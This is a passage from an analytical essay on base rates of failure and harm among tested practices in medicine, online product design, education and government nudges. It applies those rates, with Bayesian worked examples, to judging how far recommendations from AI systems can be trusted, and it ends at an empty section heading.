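Early stopping can distort the estimate in either direction. Safety boards look at the data several times during a trial, and they are more likely to stop it when chance has made the harm look larger than it is. Some of those harms would have shrunk or disappeared if the trial had continued. In CAST, the death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the placebo rate when the board stepped in and 2.4 times in the final count, so the exaggeration was slight. But a board may also stop a trial because a benefit has become unlikely,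 before the data can show that the practice is harmful.

Qureshi treated any trial that stopped early because of its data as having a high risk of bias. He does not report how many of the 63 harmful verdicts came from such trials, so we can't tell how much early stopping affects the 10 percent figure. The missed harms probably matter more, so 10 percent may be too low for the practices that researchers test.

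### Practices that nobody has tested

The rate among tested practices may differ from the rate among all established practices, because researchers tend to test the ones that somebody doubts. One rough way to correct for this is to separate practices that resemble the tested ones from those that do not.

Overall harm rate = (share resembling tested practices × 10.3%) + (remaining share × harm rate among the rest)

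If half of all practices resemble the tested ones, and 1 percent of the others are harmful, the overall rate is 0.5 × 10.3% + 0.5 × 1%, or about 5.7 percent. The half and the 1 percent are both guesses, so it helps to try other values.

| Share of practices resembling the tested ones | 1% of the rest harmful | 3% of the rest harmful | 5% of the rest harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 6.3% |
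| 50% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

The overall rate stays between about 3 and 9 percent across the table. Untested treatments whose benefit is obvious plausibly have a low harm rate. But even 5 percent may be too low if many of the other untested treatments went untested only because everyone trusted them, as people once trusted the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. The table also keeps the 10.3 percent fixed. Raising it to 15 percent to allow for missed harms would raise the central figure from 5.7 to about 8 percent.

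Two broader estimates measure different things, so they are not independent checks. The Incidental Economist's *Half of medical treatments of unknown effectiveness* reports that a project called Clinical Evidence rated 11 percent of treatments as beneficial, 23 percent as likely to be beneficial, 7 percent as a trade-off between benefits and harms, 6 percent as unlikely to be beneficial, 3 percent as likely to be ineffective or harmful, and 50 percent as of unknown effectiveness. The 3 percent combines useless treatments with harmful ones, so it overstates the share known to be harmful. It also leaves out any harmful treatments among the unknown half.

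Harris and Buchbinder's *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath* cites an estimate that about 30 percent of medical care is ineffective and another 10 percent is harmful. The match with Qureshi's 10 percent is a coincidence, because this figure is a share of the care that patients receive, whereas Qureshi's is a share of the practices that researchers tested. A practice that doctors use a million times a year counts a thousand times as much in a share of care as one they use a thousand times, so a single harmful practice could account for much of the 10 percent if it were common enough.

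When an AI system recommends an established practice that specialists have begun to question, 10 percent is a reasonable starting point. If the user knows nothing in particular about an established practice, a figure nearer 6 percent is more suitable. Neither figure applies to an intervention the system has invented.

### Frequency and severity

Some harmful practices are far worse than others, but a rate of harm counts them all equally. Encainide and flecainide caused about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months. Two other trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe found much milder effects.

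The first concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots developed in 10 percent of the patients who wore the stockings and 10.5 percent of those who did not, so the stockings made no detectable difference. But 5 percent of the patients who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1 percent of the others, or about one extra patient for every 26 who wore them.

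The other trial tested wearable activity trackers in adults who were already on a weight-loss program. After two years, those with trackers had lost an average of 3.5 kg, and those without had lost 5.9 kg. The trackers apparently made the program less effective, but the people who wore them still lost weight.

The stockings and the drugs injured similar proportions of patients, about 1 in 26 and 1 in 21, but the drugs killed people. Suppose 10 of 100 practices are harmful, and 1,000 people use each practice. If nine of the harmful practices are like the activity trackers and the tenth is like encainide, there will be 48 extra deaths, all from the tenth. If all ten are like the trackers, there will be no extra deaths, even though the harm rate is still 10 percent.

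Nobody has worked out how severity is distributed across harmful practices. Qureshi does not grade the 63 harmful practices by severity, and the 2 death-related harms among the 127 in Howick and colleagues are too few to support a rate. Death was the first-listed harm for only 40 of the 577 interventions, but a review of a treatment meant to save lives would normally count deaths as a measure of benefit rather than harm. It seems likely that most harmful practices do limited damage and a few do a great deal, but the evidence for this is mostly individual cases.

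Whether a practice counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. Some patients with inflammation inside the eye received a surgical implant that released a steroid, while others took drugs that acted on the whole body. After seven years, average visual acuity had fallen by about 6 points in the implant group and risen by about 1 point in the drug group. The implant was therefore worse than the drugs, but it may not have caused net harm, because patients with no treatment at all might have lost more of their sight.

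### The cost of useless practices

Qureshi's trials included more than two ineffective practices for every harmful one. Ineffective practices still have drawbacks, most directly their side effects, which leave patients worse off when there is no benefit to offset them.

If any net harm counts, then, many of the 152 ineffective practices were also harmful, even if the researchers did not call them that. If all of them were, the harm rate among tested practices would be 35 percent (215 of 611) instead of 10 percent. The 10 percent is best understood as the share of tested practices whose harm was serious enough for researchers to make it their conclusion.

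A useless practice can also take the place of something better. One small trial in older adults with chronic insomnia compared zopiclone, a common sleeping pill, with cognitive behavioral therapy and a placebo. Over six months, sleep efficiency (the share of time in bed spent asleep) rose from 81.4 to 90.1 percent with the therapy and fell from 82.3 to 81.9 percent with zopiclone. On most measures, the pill did no better than the placebo. Other research has linked zopiclone to next-day sleepiness and traffic collisions. A patient who took it therefore faced those risks and, if no other treatment was tried, missed one that worked. The trial had only 46 people across the three groups, so its estimate of the therapy's advantage is imprecise, though a later review also favored the therapy in the short term.

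The financial cost builds up because useless practices last a long time. Haslam and colleagues found that the cancer practices on their list had been in use for a median of nine years, and in one case 50 years, before the trial that reversed them. These are minimum figures because the team counted from the earliest published evidence of use it found. Thousands of patients received even olaratumab, which was on the market for only about three years.

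The same team cites an estimate of what avoiding such practices could save. In the Choosing Wisely campaign, US medical organizations list low-value practices, including 75 in cancer care as of May 2020. Following its recommendations was associated with savings of $19 million a quarter, or $76 million a year, among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, at cancer centers in the southwestern United States. Some low-value practices work but cost more than equally good alternatives, so only part of the saving would come from dropping treatments that do nothing.

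## Adjusting the rate to the evidence behind a recommendation

The starting estimates so far, a 25 to 50 percent failure rate and a 10 percent rate of harm, come from established practices that researchers chose to test. Some of those practices rested only on a theory of how the body works, while others already had trials behind them, so the averages are too high for some recommendations and too low for others. A user who knows what supports a recommendation can instead start from the record of claims with similar support. The most useful thing to know is whether that support includes a randomized trial.

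### Randomized and nonrandomized support

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, followed up the 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 claimed that an intervention worked. He compared each claim with other research that was similar in size, larger, or better controlled. He called a claim contradicted if that research showed the intervention was ineffective, and too strong if the benefit turned out to be at most half the original size, short-lived, or limited to fewer patients.

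| What happened to the claim | Nonrandomized studies | Randomized trials |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 4 | 3 |
| Too strong | 1 | 6 |
| Replicated | 1 | 19 |
| Never adequately retested | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 39 |

Overall, 7 of the 45 claims (16 percent) were contradicted and another 7 were too strong. Five of the six nonrandomized studies had one of these problems, compared with 9 of the 39 randomized trials (23 percent). Six studies is a very small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36 percent to almost 100 percent. The six studies also overlap, since two concerned vitamin E and two used the same group of nurses. The one that held up, a series of only 22 patients, reported that a form of vitamin A was effective against a rare leukemia.

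Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known of the contradicted claims. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed 48,470 women without randomly assigning treatment, reported 44 percent fewer coronary events among those who took hormones. In 1995 a randomized trial of 875 women found that hormones improved lipoprotein and fibrinogen levels, two surrogates for heart disease. The trial did not measure heart disease itself, but its investigators inferred that a major clinical benefit should follow.

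Two larger randomized trials then counted coronary events. In 1998 a trial of 2,763 women who already had coronary disease found no benefit. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, with 16,608 women, found 29 percent more coronary events among those on estrogen and progestin. If 1,000 women would have 20 coronary events without hormones, the nurses' study implies about 11 with hormones and the 2002 trial implies about 26.

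The nurses and their doctors decided who took hormones, so the users may have been healthier or better off to begin with. Following more women gives a more precise estimate of the difference between users and non-users, but it does not show how much of that difference the hormones caused.

The 1995 trial's surrogate results were correct, and only the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. Similarly, the other highly cited study that relied on a surrogate reported that inhaled nitric oxide improved oxygen levels in nine patients with severe lung failure, but five randomized trials with a total of 535 patients showed no clinical benefit.

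The randomized trials that were later contradicted or weakened were smaller, with a median of 624 participants against 2,165 for the others. One trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from a type of blood infection. In a trial more than ten times as large, deaths were 11 percent higher with the antibody, a difference that could be due to chance. Researchers had also had more time to retest the findings of older trials. By the time Ioannidis wrote, 8 of the 23 trials from 1990 to 1995 had been contradicted or weakened, but only 1 of the 16 later ones had.

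### Trials that pass a quality filter

The failure rate is lower for trials already screened for quality. *Evidence reversals in primary care research* (Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, 2022) studied 408 randomized trials that a service for family doctors had summarized between 2002 and 2005. The service's editors scan about 100 journals for studies that have a low risk of bias, measure outcomes patients care about and could change practice. In 2019 the team compared each trial's finding with the current entry in DynaMed, a clinical reference work. After 12 to 17 years, 35 findings (9 percent) had been reversed.

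In about half of those reversals (17 cases), later research favored a treatment that the original trial had found no better than the alternative. For example, a 2003 trial of 184 children with sore throats found no important benefit from a steroid, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that pain relief began about six hours earlier with steroids. Only 18 of the 408 trials had supported an intervention that later research did not support.

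Someone acting on a positive trial needs to know what share of positive trials fail, but the study does not report how many of the 408 were positive. If half were, the rate is 18 of 204, or 9 percent. The study also counted trials that nobody had repeated as "not reversed". If researchers retested only half of the positive trials, the rate among those is 18 of 102, or 18 percent. Both assumptions are guesses, but a rate of 5 to 20 percent seems reasonable, and it fits the 3 of 39 highly cited randomized trials that were contradicted outright.

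### What one significant result is worth

Often the evidence for a recommendation is a single trial with a statistically significant result, usually meaning a P value of 0.05 or less. The P value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. It differs from the chance that the treatment doesn't work, which also depends on how large the effects in such trials tend to be.

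Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimated those effects from the main results of 23,551 trials in Cochrane's database. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error, which measures the typical size of chance error, and called the result z. Each z is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise with a variance of 1, so the team could work out how the true effects were distributed by subtracting 1 from the variance of the z values. In one group of trials, the z values had a standard deviation of 1.74, or a variance of about 3.03. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of 2.03, or a standard deviation of 1.42.

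They then simulated a million trials and counted how often the estimated effect pointed in the same direction as the true one.

| P value of the trial | True effect points the other way | Median exaggeration of the effect | Exact repeat would be significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 9% | 1.7 times | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 5% | 1.6 times | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 2% | 1.4 times | 48% |
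| 0.001 to 0.005 | 1% | 1.4 times | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | Less than 1% | 1.2 times | 86% |

In about 2 percent of significant results, the true effect is in the opposite direction. A significant result is therefore fairly good evidence that a treatment helps rather than hurts on the outcome measured, but poor evidence of how much it helps. Significant results exaggerate effects because most trials are too small for the effects they study. The trials' median power was only 13 percent, so many reached significance only because chance inflated the result. If a second trial of the same size is not significant, that alone is weak evidence that the first result was a fluke.

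The 2 percent is an average, and small studies of subtle effects do much worse. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation of a study with 6 percent power. The statistically significant results overstated the effect nearly tenfold on average, and 24 percent of them were in the wrong direction.

### New treatments at their first trial

An AI system may also recommend something that no randomized trial has tested. The closest record is that of new treatments entering trials. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) assembled this record in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, using 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. They included only sets of trials registered at or before the start, so unpublished failures counted too. The new treatment did better than the established one slightly more than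 half the time. On average, it reduced the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by about 9 percent and the death rate by about 5 percent.

We would expect a success rate near one half if doctors follow the ethical rule of enrolling patients in a trial only when they are unsure which treatment is better. If new treatments nearly always won, doctors would soon stop being unsure. The team found that the success rate had not changed in half a century. The rate is much lower than the 77 percent of new practices that beat the standard of care in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where editors choose which trials to publish.

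Slightly under half of the new treatments did worse than the old ones, but most of the differences were small. Most of the 743 trials came from the team's earlier study of cancer trials. HealthDay reports that 30 percent of the results in that study were statistically significant, and 80 percent of those favored the new treatment. So about 24 percent of the new treatments were significantly better and 6 percent were significantly worse. *An Evidenced-Based Prior for Estimating the Treatment Effect* (Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues, 2024) found a more favorable split in 415 phase III cancer trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval. Investigators claimed that the new treatment was superior in 52 percent of these trials and inferior in 2 percent.

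These figures need two adjustments before anyone applies them to an AI system's new idea. A treatment that loses to an established one may still be better than nothing, so the 2 and 6 percent are not rates of net harm. But most treatments in such trials have already passed earlier tests that many other candidates failed. An untested idea probably has a less than even chance of beating current care.

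### Guidelines and expert confidence

AI systems can also cite clinical guidelines, which grade their own recommendations. The top grade means that doctors should use the treatment or procedure. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared the top-grade recommendations in 11 American cardiology guidelines, published between 1998 and 2007, with the next edition of each guideline. About one in five of the 619 recommendations did not keep the top grade.

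Summaries of the study differ on what that fifth includes. NEJM Journal Watch wrote that 20 percent of recommendations were missing from the next edition and that a further 9.2 percent were downgraded or reversed. Penn Today, published by the researchers' university, wrote that one in five was downgraded, reversed or omitted, which means about 11 percent were omitted. Penn Today's version is right, because it matches the finding that four in five remained.

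The next edition of a guideline kept about 90 percent of the recommendations based on multiple randomized trials, but only 74 percent of those based on opinion, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). After adjusting for differences between guidelines, the odds of losing a recommendation were about three times as high for those based on opinion as for those based on multiple trials. The odds were similarly high for recommendations based on one trial or on observational data.

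A lost recommendation was not necessarily wrong, since a committee may drop advice that has become obvious or obsolete. One that was kept may still be wrong, especially if it rests on opinion and nobody has tested it. The comparison is still a useful test of expert confidence, because the committees had given all 619 recommendations the same grade, yet those with weak evidence were lost nearly three times as often. A user who finds a top-grade recommendation should therefore also check the level of evidence, which these guidelines list separately. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* found that in the guidelines of 2013 to 2024, only 3 to 9 percent of recommendations on heart rhythm and several other topics had the highest level of evidence.

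Confidence in a biological mechanism is harder to assess. It was among the reasons doctors had adopted 13 of the 16 practices reversed in 2009, but the physicians who counted them did not look for such reasons in the 16 practices that held up in the same journal articles. If doctors had been just as confident about the mechanism in 13 of those, confidence would not predict whether a practice fails. If they had been confident in only 8, confidence would be a mild warning sign, because 13 of 21 such practices (62 percent) would have failed, compared with half of all 32.

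Highly cited findings do not seem to be more reliable either. Ioannidis matched his highly cited studies with less cited ones from the same journals and years. Of the 38 less cited studies with positive findings, 10 (26 percent) were later contradicted or found to have overstated the effect, compared with 14 of the 45 highly cited ones (31 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

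### The rates side by side

| Support for the recommendation | What counts as failure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established practice that researchers chose to test | No better than a lesser standard | 40% (146 of 363) | *A decade of reversal* |
| Highly cited nonrandomized study | Contradicted or too strong | 83% (5 of 6) | Ioannidis |
| Highly cited randomized trial | Contradicted or too strong | 23% (9 of 39) | Ioannidis |
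| Randomized trial screened for validity and relevance | Reversed in either direction | 9% (35 of 408) | Ruchon and colleagues |
| One significant randomized trial | True effect points the other way | 2%, or 5% if P is 0.01 to 0.05 | Van Zwet and colleagues |
| New treatment entering a randomized trial | Worse than the established treatment | Slightly under 50% | Djulbegovic and colleagues |
| Top-grade guideline advice based on opinion | Downgraded, reversed or dropped | 26% | Neuman and colleagues |
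| Top-grade guideline advice based on multiple trials | Downgraded, reversed or dropped | About 10% | Neuman and colleagues |

The rows use different definitions of failure, so their rates are not directly comparable. For instance, the 2 percent rate for a significant trial does not count treatments that help only a little as failures, but the rates from Ioannidis may. Comparisons are safer within one study, and both studies that compared types of evidence found that claims with weaker support failed more often.

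### Combining a starting rate with new evidence

None of these rows gives the chance of net harm. To estimate that, a user can take the starting rate of harm and adjust it with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A 10 percent chance of harm means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The rule is:

Odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the practice is harmful, divided by the chance of seeing it if the practice is not harmful. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimated probability of harm.

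Suppose an AI system recommends an established practice that specialists dispute, so the starting estimate is 10 percent. The user then finds one well-run randomized trial that favors the practice, with a P value of 0.03. Van Zwet and colleagues give such a result a 95 percent chance of having the right direction. Their model treats benefit and harm as equally likely before the trial, so the odds of 95 to 5 come entirely from the result. The favorable result is therefore 19 times as likely if the treatment helps as if it harms.

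If we treat every practice that is not harmful as helpful, the likelihood ratio for harm is 1/19. The odds of harm become 0.111 × 1/19, or 0.0058, a probability of about 0.6 percent.

But many practices neither help nor harm. A useless practice produces a favorable P value between 0.01 and 0.05 about 2 percent of the time, because results fall in that range 4 percent of the time by chance and half of them are favorable. In the model, a helpful practice produces such a result 9.5 percent of the time and a harmful one 0.5 percent. Suppose that, roughly as in Qureshi's trials, 10 percent of practices are harmful, 35 percent are useless or nearly so, and 55 percent work.

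| The practice is | Before the trial | Chance of this trial result | Before × chance | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| Useless | 35% | 2% | 0.70% | 12% |
| Helpful | 55% | 9.5% | 5.23% | 87% |

Each figure in the last column is the product beside it divided by the sum of the three products (5.98 percent). The chance of harm barely changes, at 0.8 instead of 0.6 percent, but the practice still has about a one-in-eight chance of being useless.

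What the trial measured can matter more than its P value. A treatment can improve the outcome the trial was designed to measure and do harm in some other way, as encainide and flecainide did. Suppose half of all harmful practices cause harm that the trial did not adequately measure, and that they produce favorable results as often as harmless practices do. A favorable result then provides no reassurance about that half. In the simpler calculation, the odds become (0.05 × 1/19 + 0.05) ÷ 0.90, or 0.058, and the chance of harm falls only from 10 to 5.5 percent. If the trial measured only a surrogate, the chance might hardly fall at all.

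The calculation can also count the same evidence twice. If doctors adopted the practice because of this trial, and the starting rate comes from practices adopted on similar trials, that rate already reflects this kind of evidence. The user should also search for all trials of the practice, because the likelihood ratio of 19 does not apply if this trial is the most favorable of several.

### When more than one reference class fits

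The estimated chance that a result has the wrong direction depends on which past trials the user compares it with, even if the user has the right trial and the right arithmetic. For a result exactly at P = 0.05, at least three classes of past trials are defensible. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) examined 178 phase III trials that compared a treatment with a placebo, and estimated a 3 percent chance that the direction is wrong. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) adjusted for the tendency to publish significant results and estimated a 10 percent chance for trials in Cochrane reviews and 15 percent for trials in American and European registries.

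The next table shows the simpler calculation for each class, again assuming that the trial measured any harm that matters. It uses both starting rates of harm for established practices, 10 percent if specialists question the practice and 6 percent otherwise.

| Reference class for the trial | Result is right : wrong | Chance of harm, starting from 6% | Chance of harm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
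| Phase III placebo trials | 97 : 3 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Trials in Cochrane reviews | 90 : 10 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Trials in registries | 85 : 15 | 1.1% | 1.9% |

The estimates for the same trial differ almost tenfold. If it was a phase III placebo trial, the narrowest class seems the best fit, but that class has the fewest trials, and the 2020 estimate predates the adjustment for selective publication. Sherry and colleagues found the same problem in cancer research. Phase III cancer trials had a median power of 49 percent, compared with 13 percent for Cochrane trials in general, so correcting their results with the general record made the treatments look less effective than correcting them with the cancer record did.

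The choice of reference class also affects the estimated failure rate. Suppose an AI system repeats a top-grade guideline recommendation that rests only on opinion. It has a 26 percent chance of being downgraded, reversed or dropped in the next edition if we class it with similar guideline advice, but a 40 percent chance of reversal if we class it as an established practice that somebody has reason to test. The guideline figure covers only one revision and includes advice that committees dropped for other reasons, while the reversal figure comes from practices that researchers selected for testing.

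Neither class is clearly better, so the user should report a range of about 25 to 40 percent and say which class each end comes from. It is best to choose the classes before looking up their rates, because anyone who already likes or dislikes a recommendation can usually find a class whose rate supports that view.

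## Failure rates outside medicine

AI systems also advise businesses, schools and governments, where the medical record may be a poor guide. Three fields outside medicine run randomized trials often enough to have their own failure rates: online product design, education, and government programs that try to change behavior with letters and reminders. In these fields, between about half and nine tenths of the tested ideas showed no clear benefit. The share that did measurable harm ranged from 3 percent in education to about a third at Microsoft. Much of this variation probably comes from which ideas people test and how large the trials are, so one field's rate doesn't carry over to another.

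### Online product changes

Software companies test changes to a product with A/B tests, which randomly show some users the current version and others the new one. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects estimates of how often these changes improve a company's main measure of success. The rate was 33 percent at Microsoft, 15 percent at its search engine Bing, 10 percent at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 percent for Airbnb's search. These figures are approximate because companies may count successes differently.

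Of the ideas Microsoft teams believed in enough to build, about a third significantly improved their target metric, a third made no significant difference, and a third made it significantly worse, according to slides by Dmitriev (2016).

When so few ideas work, a significant result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and its tests have 80 percent power. It will detect 80 of the good ideas. Of the other 900, 22 or 23 (about 2.5 percent) will look like improvements by chance, so about 22 percent of the apparent successes are false. If power is only 20 percent, the company detects 20 good ideas, and more than half of its apparent successes are false.

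Kohavi and colleagues apply this reasoning to a published test in which a new web page supposedly increased conversions (visitors taking the desired action) by 337 percent. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new one had 12 from 75, with a P value of 0.009. But a test that small had only about 3 percent power to detect a 10 percent improvement, which would be large for one change. Even assuming Microsoft's success rate of 33 percent, the highest on their list, they put the chance that the result was a false positive at 63 percent.

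### Large trials in education

*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) analyzed 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in the UK and the National Center for Educational Evaluation (NCEE) in the US commissioned the trials. Both require publication of every result, so the sample includes the failures.

The programs raised attainment by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary. With an effect of that size, a random pupil from the program would outscore a random pupil from the comparison group 51.7 percent of the time, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*. If the program had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent.

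Thirty-two trials (23 percent) found a significant benefit, four (3 percent) found significant harm, and 105 (74 percent) found neither. Some of those 105 programs may have worked, because the average trial had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also compared how well a useful effect and no effect fitted each trial's data. By that test, 38 percent of the trials supported no effect, 23 percent supported a benefit, and 40 percent were uninformative.

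The 3 percent harm rate is just as uncertain. If none of the 141 programs had any effect, chance alone would produce three or four significantly harmful results. But if 14 of the programs lowered scores by 0.06, trials with average power would detect only about three of them. Four harmful results are therefore compatible both with no harmful programs and with a harm rate of 10 percent.

The average effect was far below the 0.40 found in a synthesis of more than 800 earlier meta-analyses. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis offer three possible explanations. The research behind the programs may be unreliable, the programs may have turned sound research into poor classroom practice, or the trials may have been too insensitive to detect the programs' effects. For example, one trial paid pupils to increase their motivation but measured the result by national exam scores. The first explanation matters most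 for AI advice, since a system that relies on the same research would also overestimate the programs' effects.

### Government nudges

A nudge, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, changes how people encounter a choice while leaving their options and financial incentives essentially the same. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with those run by two large government nudge units in the US, whose 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge increased the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

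DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In their 2020 working paper, the median nudge in the journals reached 484 people, compared with 10,006 in the government trials. As in medicine, significant results from such small trials tend to exaggerate the effect. The supplement to *RCTs to Scale* gives the results for individual nudges.

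| Result | Nudges in journals | Nudges by government units |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 40 (54%) | 116 (48%) |
| Not significant, leaning positive | 28 (38%) | 79 (33%) |
| Not significant, leaning negative | 6 (8%) | 33 (14%) |
| Significant harm to the intended outcome | 0 | 13 (5%) |
| Total | 74 | 241 |

Some nudges backfire, though someone who read only the journals might conclude that none do. In one of the government trials, a website redesigned to encourage applications to a city board reduced them. If no nudge had any effect, chance could explain about six of the 13 statistically significant harms. It would explain fewer if many nudges worked. Many probably did work a little, because the nonsignificant results were positive more than twice as often as negative.

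DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 researchers, practitioners and others to predict the results. The median forecast for the government units was 4 percentage points, almost three times the true figure. People who worked in nudge units came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points. The other forecasters may have relied too much on published studies, and an AI system that takes those studies at face value would make the same mistake.

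### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The staff of a program and the people it serves can't reliably tell whether it is doing harm. In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, developed a program to keep boys in two Massachusetts cities out of crime. He was convinced it would be valuable but wanted a proper assessment, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995).

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists matched 650 boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, including health, family circumstances and aggressiveness. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would have a counselor. Counselors saw the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. The counselors tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camp, and advised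 their families. The other boys received no special services. Wartime shortages reduced the study to 253 pairs in 1942.

Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the men and found that those who had received counseling were no better off on any outcome and worse off on several. Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* reports that they were more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder and to die before the age of 35. Those who had committed a crime were also more likely than offenders in the control group to have committed another. Yet NZ Skeptics reports that about two thirds of the treated men felt the project had helped them. The men could not see how their lives would have gone without it, but researchers could estimate this from the control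 group.

Later evidence weakens the finding on early death. Welsh and colleagues followed the men until the end of 2017, when 231 of 253 treated men and 215 of 253 controls had died. The treated men's death rate was 18 percent higher, but the data were compatible with anything from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Welsh told Northeastern University that the earlier mortality finding "might have been a singular event". His team did not re-examine crime, drinking or mental illness, so those findings stand, although McCord compared many outcomes and some of the differences could be due to chance.

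The evidence of harm is firmer for Scared Straight programs, which take young people to prisons to frighten them away from crime, because several trials tested them. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine American trials with 946 participants and concluded that such programs did more harm than doing nothing. In the 2022 Cochrane version of the review, the odds of delinquency were about 1.5 to 2 times as high with the program as without it, depending on which of the weaker trials the reviewers left out.

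### Comparing the fields

The medical row in this table uses Qureshi's count of established practices.

| Field | Significantly harmful | No clear effect | How ideas reach a trial | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product changes at Microsoft | About 33% | About 33% | A team believes in the idea and testing is cheap | 3 days to 3 months across the industry |
| Education | 3% | 74% | Funders or governments pick promising programs | Often a school year or more |
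| Government nudges | 5% | 46% | Agencies agree to a low-cost change | About 7 to 11 months, including planning |
| Established medical practices | 10% | 25% to 35% | Often, somebody doubts the practice | Often years |

The harm column does not rank the fields by danger. At Microsoft, "harmful" means a metric fell, perhaps by a tiny amount, during a test the company could stop. A large platform has enough users to detect small losses, whereas a small loss in an education trial would usually count as no clear effect. If schools could run trials as large as Microsoft's, many of the 74 percent would probably be found to help or hurt slightly.

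The cost of testing affects which ideas get tested. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), so they can afford to try weak ideas. An EEF trial costs about £500,000, and applicants must first present evidence that their program works. These screened programs did not succeed more often than Microsoft's ideas, though low statistical power may have hidden some successes.

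Fast results limit the damage from a bad idea. A company can withdraw a harmful product change within days, whereas nobody detected harm from the Cambridge-Somerville program for about 30 years. But a short test can only measure short-term outcomes, such as clicks. Clicks are a surrogate outcome, and a change that increases them this week could still drive users away over the following year.

### New ideas and established treatments

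Product ideas and established treatments belong to different reference classes, even when both are tested in randomized experiments. A product team usually tests an idea before anyone depends on it, and the idea has to beat a current version that may already have survived many tests. An established treatment is in regular use when researchers test it, and it may only have to beat a placebo or an older treatment.

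The closest medical match for a product idea is a new treatment entering a large trial. In the cancer trials described earlier, about 24 percent of new treatments were significantly better than the established one and 6 percent were significantly worse. The share that were better falls within the 8 to 33 percent range for software. The share that were worse is much lower than the one third at Microsoft, probably because new drugs have already passed earlier tests and because cancer trials are too small to detect slight harms.

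Suppose an AI system recommends a new checkout page for an online store. A manager who applied the 40 percent reversal rate from medicine might expect as many as 60 of every 100 such ideas to work, but 8 to 33 would be more realistic. If the system instead recommends keeping a page that the store has used for years, the software rates are of little use, because they come from tests of changes. The record of established medical practices is a closer comparison, but it deserves little weight because it comes from a different field.

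### Policies that nobody has tested

Governments adopt most national policies without a randomized trial. It is hard to give half a country a new tax system or retirement age, and a policy that changes prices or wages also affects people outside the group that receives it. These policies therefore have no recorded failure rate, and applying medicine's 10 percent harm rate to them would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

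The harm rates in the table run from 3 to 33 percent, and national policies may fall outside that range because they differ so much from web pages and reminder letters. A wide starting range of 2 to 40 percent for the chance of harm therefore seems reasonable, though it is a judgment. The chance of no clear benefit, which includes the chance of harm, could be from 40 to 90 percent.

The user should then check whether the decision changes within the range. Suppose a policy has a 40 percent chance of gaining $100 million and would lose $200 million if it backfired. If the chance of backfiring is 2 percent, the expected gain is $36 million (40 − 4). If it is 40 percent, the expected loss is $40 million (80 − 40). An AI system that gives a single confident figure for such a policy hides that the decision depends on the unknown chance of backfiring.

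Sometimes part of a policy belongs to a field with trials, which narrows the range for that part. If a government plans to collect more tax by sending reminder letters, the nudge units' record is a good starting point, and the expected improvement is nearer 1.4 percentage points than 8.7. For a national tutoring program, the education trials are the better guide. Even then, results under ideal conditions may not hold in ordinary use. The average effect in the EEF's trials was 0.05 standard deviations when developers were closely involved and conditions were favorable, but 0.01 under more typical conditions.

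## Whether AI advice is more or less reliable than the expert record

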